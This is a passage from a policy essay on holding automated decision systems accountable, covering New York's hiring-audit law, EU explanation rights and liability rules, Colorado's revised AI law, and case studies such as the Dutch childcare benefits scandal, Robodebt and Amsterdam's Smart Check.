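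Missing data can change this result considerably. Suppose another 20 candidates did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their ratio would fall to 0.67. If the tool selected all 20 women instead, the ratio would rise to 1.

In Gerchick's sample, 83 per cent of audits lacked the race or sex of some candidates. Most of the published ratios were above 0.8. But in audits that disclosed how many candidates had missing data, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all those candidates belonged to the group in question. The share was 28 per cent under the milder assumption that they resembled the other candidates.

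Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data when they don't have enough historical data, and at least one audit used randomly generated scores. It also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own candidates.

The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The agency agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

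Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Stricter enforcement could lead more employers to publish audits, but Local Law 144 does not forbid a tool with a poor impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its audit duty, though it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

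### Audit-washing

Gerchick and colleagues note a concern about "audit-washing", in which a weak audit makes a system look safer or fairer than it is. One auditor in their sample said tools met its standards even though demographic data were missing for most candidates. The team found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. A weak audit could do more harm than no audit, because an employer or job applicant who sees a pass may stop asking questions.

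Defenders of auditing reply that this would be fixed if auditors were independent and had access to the system, and if poor results had consequences. Local Law 144 was weak on all three. The law barred the auditor from having a financial stake in the result, but the employer still chose and paid the auditor. Neither the employer nor the auditor usually had access to the vendor's training data or to how its software worked. A poor result had no consequences under the law. The law's record is therefore better evidence against this kind of audit than against auditing in general.

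The remedy would also need competent staff with time to check. DCWP was independent of the employers and could fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day. It had the same 32 published audits as the comptroller's staff. But it did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, and it missed at least 16 of the potential problems that the comptroller's staff found.

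## Accountability: explanations, liability and penalties

If the benefits office wrongly refuses an application, it faces no consequences unless someone takes the matter to a body with power over the office (a forum, in Bovens's terms). An applicant can demand an explanation and appeal, an injured person can sue, and a regulator can impose a fine. All three depend on information that the office or the vendor holds.

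### Who can ask for an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended law, this right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, but she does not have to prove the harm before asking for an explanation.

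The right does not cover systems that help run critical infrastructure, or AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. EU or national law can create further exceptions.

An applicant refused by the benefits office would qualify for an explanation under Article 86. The office might tell her that the system recommended refusal because of a recorded income of 2,400 euros a month, and that a caseworker agreed. If she earns 1,400 euros, she would know which payslip to send to correct the record. But Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation and does not entitle her to a new decision, so she would have to use whatever appeal national law provides. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take her complaint into account in its supervision, but the article does not require it to decide her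 case.

An older right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 then entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

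The word "solely" in the GDPR seems to exclude the benefits office, where a caseworker makes every decision. Article 86 of the AI Act has no such condition, so it covers many decisions in which a person takes part. The EU's highest court has also read the GDPR's condition more broadly than its wording suggests.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

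The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. It had also warned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank were treated as making a decision. SCHUFA would not owe the customer an explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

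The ruling concerned a score that one company sends to another, so it does not directly settle the benefits office's case. But under its reasoning, a human decision in name only is a weak defence. In the earlier example, caseworkers short of time approved 4,400 recommendations a month without reading them. One of those applicants could plausibly argue that the system had decided her case, and claim the GDPR's stronger rights.

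### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment had found that she could not afford it. The company that made the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, despite the refusal.

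In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of an automated decision. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company also cannot avoid the duty by arguing that its system is too complicated.

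The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. Günther and colleagues warn that such a counterfactual explanation may no longer hold if other facts about her change before she reapplies.

The words "actually applied" give applicants some protection against explanations that merely sound plausible, but it is harder to check whether an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the customer needed the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores the company had produced using the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list would let her see whether the company had treated her like everyone else, but it could also expose other people's data and the company's trade secrets.

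The Court of Justice resolved this conflict by requiring a company that claims secrecy to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. The judges held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

### The German courts after the two rulings

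*Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) describes four cases in which SCHUFA's disputes continued before the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's top civil court. The cases concern how much SCHUFA must reveal about the origin of its scores. The title, "the principle of ineffectiveness in German SCHUFA case law", plays on the EU principle that national courts must make EU rights effective.

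Germany's top civil court ruled in October 2026 that SCHUFA cannot rely on a blanket claim of secrecy and must explain how it weighs each type of data, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). The court also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. It sent the four cases back to a court in Dresden for rehearing.

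These rulings make the right stronger in law than it has been in practice. The Austrian customer won a final judgment in October 2019, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce it even though the company had given her nothing further. More than five years passed before the Court of Justice explained what she could demand, and her case then returned to the Vienna court. Few people would pursue a dispute over a 10-euro phone contract for that long. Her case helps later applicants because companies now have less room to argue about what they must disclose.

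### Suing for damage

An explanation can help someone challenge a decision, but compensation requires a legal claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, expressly including software, whether or not they were careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

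Suppose an AI system in an insulin pump calculates the wrong dose and injures a patient. The patient has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. Under the directive, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

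The court presumes that the pump was defective if any of these applies:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The pump breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove a defect or causal link, the court also presumes it once she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption with its own evidence.

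These rules give manufacturers a reason to keep good records. Without the rules, a manufacturer with no logs might benefit because the patient would lack proof. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product without a legally required logging function, which a court may presume to be defective. A transparency duty then affects who pays for the injury, even if nobody would have read the logs in time to prevent it.

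The directive would rarely help benefits applicants. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or discrimination on its own. An applicant who loses six months of income support would therefore have to rely on national law.

The proposed AI Liability Directive could have helped with some of these other claims, because it covered fault-based cases and would have made evidence about AI easier to obtain. Bauer notes that the Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and has proposed no successor.

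Even a favourable rule may not make a company bear the full cost of its errors. In Bauer's model of contractual guarantees, the payment has to rise as proof becomes less likely. If each failure costs customers 1,000 euros and they can prove only half of the failures, the company must pay 2,000 euros for each proven failure to cover the total loss. But a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, and Bauer points out that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

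### Fines and other penalties under the AI Act

Regulators can impose penalties without waiting for a victim to sue. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a breach of providers' main duties, or of deployers' duties under Article 26, can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can cost up to 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

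The 15-million-euro tier does not mention Article 27, on rights impact assessments, or Article 86, on the right to an explanation. So an office that ignores a request for an explanation does not face that fine for that alone. Member states must provide penalties for any infringement of the Act, so national law may fill the gap. Member states also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, so the benefits office might face no fine at all.

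Authorities have other powers that could matter more. If a vendor's technical documentation or registration is missing and the vendor does not correct this, Article 83 requires the authority to restrict the system or make the vendor withdraw it, even if it has harmed nobody. If a system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 82 requires the authority to make the vendor or office remove the danger.

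Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) explains that enforcement formally began on 2 August 2026 for rules already in force, such as the bans on prohibited practices. The main duties for listed high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how authorities punish breaches of them.

### When prevention is cheaper than the penalty

The economic case for penalties is that they make prevention the cheaper choice. If C is the cost of preventing a breach, p the probability that an authority detects and punishes it, and F the penalty, prevention pays when:

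C < p × F

Suppose preventing a breach costs a vendor 2 million euros and the penalty is 15 million. Prevention is then cheaper only if the chance that an authority proves the breach is above 2/15, or about 13 per cent. Transparency works by raising that chance. If it is 5 per cent without logs, the expected penalty is 750,000 euros, and the vendor saves money by taking the risk. If logs raise it to 20 per cent, the expected penalty is 3 million euros, and prevention is cheaper.

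The threshold depends heavily on the size of the vendor. The 2026 amendments extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", companies which Reed Smith describes as having fewer than 750 employees and turnover below 150 million euros. Assuming that the authority imposes the maximum fine, the results are:

| Vendor | Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Detection needed for €2 million of prevention to pay |
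|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | €40 million | €1.2 million | Never pays |
| Small mid-cap | €120 million | €3.6 million | Above 56% |
| Larger company | €400 million | €15 million | Above 13% |
| Multinational | €5 billion | €150 million | Above 1.3% |

For the small company, even certain detection would not justify the expense. Actual fines may also fall well below the maximum. If the larger company expected to pay only 3 million euros, the chance of detection needed to justify the expense would rise from 13 to 67 per cent. If the fine were 15 million euros but spending 2 million only halved the chance of a breach, the chance of detection would have to exceed 27 per cent.

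But a vendor could lose more than the fine. If the authority also withdrew the system, costing the vendor 20 million euros in profit, the total loss would be 35 million euros and the threshold would drop to about 6 per cent. Compensation claims and lost customers would lower it further.

The inequality predicts when a company will try to avoid a penalty, which does not always mean avoiding harm. Suppose an authority can easily detect missing documents but is unlikely to be able to show that the model is inaccurate. A vendor could spend 200,000 euros on perfect files, leave a 2-million-euro fault in the model and still escape punishment. Article 99 partly counters this by requiring authorities to consider how many people the breach affected and how much damage they suffered, but these factors affect the fine only after the authority has found a breach.

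### Where deterrence can fail

People who never contest a decision do not raise the probability of detection. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 300 people each month who are each entitled to 600 euros a month, and 10 per cent of them appeal successfully. The office pays those 30 people what it already owed them and keeps the 162,000 euros a month it owes the other 270. Without a penalty or a duty to reopen similar cases, better explanations reduce this gain only if they persuade more people to appeal.

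A single successful appeal can still protect the others if it leads an authority to examine the logs and find everyone affected by the same error. Under Article 85, any person or organisation can complain if they have grounds to suspect a breach, so a charity could act after seeing several similar refusals. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, which could include a caseworker. Consumer groups can now also enforce the Act through collective lawsuits. Those suits target businesses, so they would help a bank's customers more than benefits applicants.

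Money also cannot repair some losses, since back payments do not undo an eviction and damages do not restore a patient's health. Defenders of deterrence reply that penalties work mainly because organizations expect them. An office that fears a fine next year may correct its system now, before anyone loses a home. This is a good argument if the office believes a fine is likely, but a weak one where national law exempts public bodies from fines.

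Weak enforcement makes punishment less likely and leads people to expect it less. New York's hiring law, discussed earlier, shows how little a duty may achieve when the regulator relies on complaints and overlooks problems in published audits. The years of litigation over credit scores show that even determined complainants can struggle.

Large penalties do occur, though. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects Article 22 of the GDPR to an 825-million-euro fine on Uber. *Uber's €825 Million GDPR Fine* (Duman, 2026) attributes the fine to automated deactivations of drivers without human review. Even with only a 1 per cent chance of detection, a fine of that size could justify spending 8 million euros on prevention. One fine cannot show how other companies respond, but it makes the risk harder for them to treat as theoretical.

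Accountability can also shift blame to the overseer, as it did after the Tempe crash. Article 99 partly limits this by fining organisations, such as the vendor and the office, rather than an individual caseworker. But authorities must consider the technical and organisational measures an organisation took. The office could cite its training records, argue that the caseworker ignored clear instructions, and then discipline her.

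An overseer's best defence may be better records. If the logs show that she had 17 minutes for a file that needs 30, they suggest that the managers who set her workload are responsible. But a duty to keep logs can also expose her to blame if the logs record her approval and leave out her working conditions.

### Colorado's revised law

Colorado has moved towards explanations and appeals and away from assessments before use. Its 2024 AI Act regulated "high-risk" systems broadly, as the EU does. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while the AI company xAI sought an injunction against the law. President Trump had also criticised the law in an executive order. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026),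 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the replacement to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delayed it.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the replacement drops several procedural duties, including impact assessments. The new law keeps notice, explanation and a form of appeal. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a deployer must tell people when it uses a system that materially influences an important decision about them, though a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse decision, the person can ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider the case.

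The law's definition of human review is stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act in some respects. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not default to the system's output. In the benefits example, the reviewer would have to look at the payslip, not just the recommendation. However, deployers only have to offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

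| | European Union | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | On request, covering the system's role and the decision's main elements (AI Act) | Within 30 days of an adverse decision, describing the decision and the system's role |
| Human review | For certain solely automated decisions (GDPR) | For adverse decisions that a system materially influenced, where commercially reasonable |
| Trade secrets | An authority or court decides what the person may see (GDPR) | The deployer may withhold them but must say so |
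| Records | Deployers keep logs for at least six months (AI Act) | Deployers keep compliance records for at least three years |
| Private lawsuits | People can sue for breaches of their data protection rights (GDPR) | No new right to sue |

DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Colorado law covers decisions about public benefits, unlike comparable rules in California. It is less clear whether Colorado's duties bind a government benefits office, because the statute defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado". California lets people opt out of automated decisions unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer.

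Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a company can correct a violation, he must notify the company and can sue only if it fails to correct the violation within 60 days. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. For other violations, the notice period weakens deterrence, because a first offender that corrects its conduct in time pays no penalty. In the inequality, F is then zero for the first detection, however high p is.

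The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Existing law may put more pressure on companies. Compliance with the new act is no defence to a discrimination claim, and courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. The act also voids contract terms that would make one of them cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct, so a software vendor cannot pass that cost to its customers by contract.

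## The objection that transparency does not prevent direct harm

Appeals, lawsuits and fines usually begin after someone has lost money, a home or their health. A broader objection to transparency duties is that information about a system does not stop the system from hurting people. The objection concerns direct harm, meaning the injury or loss that follows when someone acts on an output. It has four premises:

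1. Direct harm occurs when someone acts on an output.
2. Disclosure changes what people know but leaves the output as it was.
3. Knowledge prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time.
4. Transparency duties do not themselves require anyone to take that action.

Suppose the benefits system wrongly recommends refusing an applicant who qualifies for income support. The vendor's documents are complete, the log records the recommendation, and the refusal letter explains the decision clearly. If the caseworker sends the letter, the applicant still cannot pay her rent.

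Premise 2 is the weakest. Documenting an output does not change it, but a vendor that knows it must report its error rate may build a more accurate system, which changes later outputs. Premise 4 is mostly right about the AI Act. The Act requires the office to suspend a system that presents a risk, but that duty is separate from the duties to inform, document and keep logs.

The objection comes in three versions, each with a different conclusion:

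- Transparency never prevents direct harm.
- Transparency does not prevent direct harm by itself.
- Transparency makes unsafe systems look legitimate, and so displaces measures that would prevent harm.

The premises support only the claim that transparency is not enough by itself. The claim that it never prevents harm would follow only if nobody ever acted on the information in time. The displacement claim also needs the premise that lawmakers, officials or the public accept disclosure as a substitute for safety. Several government welfare systems provide evidence on these claims.

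### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit to about 583,000 households, according to the country's data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority used a model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a self-learning model with a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality.

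Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Many had to repay thousands of euros, which pushed some families into poverty.

Hardly anyone outside the tax authority could see how it chose whom to investigate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), even the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications did not learn why the model had flagged them. Outsiders noticed the pattern from its effects. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that a daycare centre in Almere realised half its parents had lost their benefit, and almost all of those affected had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official was keeping records on parents with two nationalities. Both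 told the regulator, which began an investigation.

When the press reported the investigation in May 2019, the tax authority denied the claim. The regulator concluded in July 2020 that the authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Its chairman said the authority had misled the regulator several times, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021.

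Secrecy probably prolonged the harm. If the tax authority had published its list of indicators, a lawyer or member of parliament could have challenged its use of nationality without understanding the rest of the model. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the authority should have deleted its data on dual nationality in 2014 but still held it for 1.4 million people four years later. The authority said it had stopped using the data in the model in October 2018, seven months before the press reports. Publicity therefore cannot explain that change, but the regulator's enquiries might.

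But publishing the indicators might not have prevented the harm. A parliamentary inquiry found that MPs and the press had helped create a hype about fraud, and that those in power were "blind to people", according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The inquiry also warned that a similar scandal could happen again. The model selected families for scrutiny, but officials harmed them by demanding the money back. A published model could have kept selecting families for the same treatment as long as politicians wanted a hard line on fraud.

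### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a better test of whether understanding a system is enough to prevent harm, because anyone could understand its main rule. The scheme looked for people the government had supposedly overpaid in benefits. It relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's income evenly over a period.

Suppose a woman earns 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights makes it appear that she earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight while claiming benefits, when she earned nothing. The government could demand repayment of money she was entitled to.

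The government recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people this way, according to SBS. The public inquiry's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, found that the method was neither accurate nor lawful.

People inside and outside government had warned about the scheme for years. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that in 2014, the year before the scheme began, an assistant director in the department that designed it was concerned that nobody had tested the proposal with legal, policy or outside experts. In November 2014, a second department received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, the inquiry found no evidence that this department passed the advice on.

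Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's overview of the findings, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). A government lawyer raised concerns in 2017, but nobody acted on them, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). Neilson's *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (2023) reports that in September 2017 one department's lawyers sought advice to justify income averaging while others questioned whether it was lawful. The government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019.

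Five years had passed since the legal advice. If the benefits office kept running its system for five years after a similar warning, the system would make 30,000 wrong recommendations.

Robodebt is strong evidence that a simple rule and public criticism do not prevent harm by themselves. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government accepted that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the inquiry also criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. Independent watchdogs were therefore not enough either.

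However, Robodebt was only partly transparent. The public could work out how averaging produced false debts, but it did not have the 2014 legal advice. Defenders of transparency can reasonably argue that Robodebt might never have started if the department had been required to send that advice to a body that could block the scheme.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city was trying to avoid another scandal. Caseworkers already chose which applications to investigate, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing.

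Smart Check was unusually transparent. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions are easier to follow than those of most models, and it used only 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It consulted its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

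When the city's analysts tested the first version in May 2022, they found that it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men. The analysts could not see this from the list of 15 characteristics and had to compare the model's mistakes across groups, using data on nationality and gender that the model did not use.

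The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They changed how heavily different past cases counted in the model's training, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. The city then tried the model on real applications from April to July 2023. According to the Pulitzer Center, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system.

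Outside pressure alone did not make the city stop. The Participation Council, a 15-member group of benefits recipients and advocates, had enough information to object, and in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. In response to the council's advice, the city reduced the number of characteristics and removed age, but it continued with the project, which the council had no power to stop.

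Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, received the code and documents as soon as it asked for them, and its reporters used them to confirm the bias in the first version for themselves. But the city ended the project because of its own pilot, so this case is better evidence for testing than for public disclosure. Testing still depended on transparency towards the people in charge, because the results had to reach officials who understood them and could cancel the system.

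The pilot could still cause harm because it used real applicants, and the city may have investigated some of them needlessly. It limited that harm to a few months. A longer test on old applications might have prevented more of it, but the first version had appeared corrected on past data, and the correction did not fully hold for new applicants.

The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register illustrates how little public disclosure can reveal. It marks Smart Check as out of use, but after its last update, in September 2025, it still listed fairer treatment and better accuracy than staff as advantages of the model. A resident could not learn from the entry that Smart Check had failed.

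Amsterdam's experience has not settled whether governments should use such models at all. In May 2026, a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

Other fields have much longer experience with mandatory disclosure. For years, the most popular success story was restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County. After a hidden-camera television report showed filthy kitchens, the county began issuing grade cards to restaurants in January 1998. Inspectors had long visited restaurants, but now diners could see an A, B or C in the window.

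*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B. More generous inspectors could also have explained the higher scores, so Jin and Leslie examined hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which fell by 20 per cent.

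Later work has cast doubt on that last figure, which would otherwise be direct evidence that disclosure prevents harm. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected about five times as much hospital data as the original study. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the original study period, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994 as the outbreak subsided. When they applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found almost the same apparent effect in counties that had not changed their grading.

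Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions still fell in Los Angeles compared with northern and central California. They accepted that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene there too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that a local policy was unlikely to have had an immediate effect across ten counties. The main source of the outbreak appeared to be a single egg ranch, and the state had responded with stricter rules for egg producers.

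The critics have the better explanation for the fall in illness, because it also accounts for the counties without new grades. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so it remains plausible that the cards made restaurants cleaner. Evidence from New York City is more favourable. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports that salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3 per cent a year compared with the rest of the state after grades were introduced. But this was a comparison of trends, not an experiment, so something else in the city could have caused the decline.

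### When disclosure changes behaviour

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) examines eight American disclosure systems to find out why some work better than others. It distinguishes between disclosure that changes behaviour and disclosure that achieves its aim. If shoppers read nutrition labels and switch to biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease.

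For a disclosure law to work, people usually have to notice the new information and change what they do, and the organisation that disclosed it has to notice their response and change in turn. Fung and colleagues found that this happens only when the information becomes part of people's routine decisions. Diners see the grade in a restaurant's window as they decide where to eat, but patients seldom see safety data when they choose a hospital, and many have little choice anyway.

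In a benefits office, transparency fails at an early step because an applicant who learns that the system has a high error rate cannot take her claim to a competing office. Fung and colleagues similarly say that labels on hazardous substances at work have a small effect because employees have little choice about where they work and little power to change conditions there.

Mortgage lending is a more useful comparison because the information also goes to people with power. A 1975 American law, strengthened in 1989, requires banks to disclose their lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Campaigners used the data to pressure banks, and regulators considered it when banks asked permission to merge. Fung and colleagues cite research suggesting that this improved minority groups' access to mortgages in the 1990s. It is hard to separate the effect of disclosure from that of the regulators'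 power over mergers, but the regulators needed the data to use that power well.

*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* similarly finds that disclosure policies on pollution and other environmental problems often fail to change behaviour, and that those tied to legal consequences show the most promise.

Organisations sometimes act before anyone reads their disclosures. Fung and colleagues report that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public first saw their figures. This is evidence against premise 2, since the prospect of disclosure changed the manufacturers' plans.

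But organisations may also improve the published figure without reducing the harm. Some manufacturers changed how they estimated their pollution, and others may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were more toxic. Similarly, if the benefits vendor fixed 100 of its monthly errors, none of them about self-employed applicants, its published error rate would fall from 5 to 4 per cent, but self-employed applicants would still face a rate of 20 per cent.

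*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined 18 transparency policies and found that they were frequently ineffective or counterproductive. It recommends accurate information that serves ordinary people's needs, and rules that keep ahead of attempts to find loopholes. Restaurant grading in Los Angeles was the book's model of good design, so the doubts about the grades' health benefits weaken the case for simple public ratings, though they matter less for disclosure to regulators.

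### Why mandated disclosure often fails

Ben-Shahar and Schneider are much more pessimistic in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010). They reviewed research on loans, medical consent, contracts and other fields, and concluded that disclosure regularly fails to improve people's decisions. Disclosure can succeed only if lawmakers choose the right information, organisations provide it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it well, all of which are difficult.

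Making one document clearer does not solve the problem if people receive too many documents. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this the accumulation problem in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015). They describe an American regulator's improved mortgage form, which did well in laboratory tests, but real borrowers receive at least 50 forms when they complete a purchase. An applicant to the benefits office might similarly receive a privacy notice, a notice about AI, eligibility rules and instructions for appealing in the same envelope.

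The harm can also be unequal. Better-educated and wealthier people gain more from complex information, and those who most need protection often gain the least from it. This is a serious concern for benefits applicants, some of whom may struggle to read a refusal letter or have no time to contest it.

A critic in The Regulatory Review argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring many situations where disclosure seems to work. Their evidence also mainly concerns members of the public facing unfamiliar decisions, and they accept that people become expert at decisions they make regularly. Most of the information the AI Act requires goes to deployers and authorities, so Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies more to notices and explanations for applicants than to a vendor's technical file. However, the experiments with clinicians and other overseers found that expertise does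 not guarantee that disclosure will work.

### Does disclosure displace stronger measures?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure can make people worse off by weakening other protections. American courts can strike down an oppressive contract term, but often only if the company hid it or took the customer by surprise. A company that disclosed the term can argue that it did neither. In a 2006 case against the phone company Cingular, a court rejected a customer's challenge to an arbitration clause because he had unlimited time to read it.

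A vendor could make the same argument about the benefits system. If the system's manual warns that it is less accurate for self-employed people, the vendor might claim that the office knowingly accepted the risk. The warning would then protect the vendor without helping any applicant. This argument has limited support under the AI Act, because the vendor must also reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible.

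Passing a disclosure rule may also keep lawmakers from adopting stronger protections, because they may think they have solved the problem and avoid the harder and less popular work of writing them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider offer this as a plausible account of how lawmakers behave, but they do not measure how often it happens. To measure it, researchers would have to estimate which laws a legislature would have passed if disclosure had not been an option.

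Colorado's decision to drop impact assessments and keep explanations partly fits the argument. But the state was under outside pressure, and it might have ended up with a weaker law if disclosure had not been available as a compromise.

Recent American financial regulation also gives some reason to doubt that disclosure holds back stronger rules. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring company reports less often and repealing its climate disclosure rules, as part of a wider move towards deregulation. If disclosure were holding back stronger rules, they might appear when regulators cut back disclosure, but here both seem to be losing support. This is one field in one country, and politics may explain the whole pattern.

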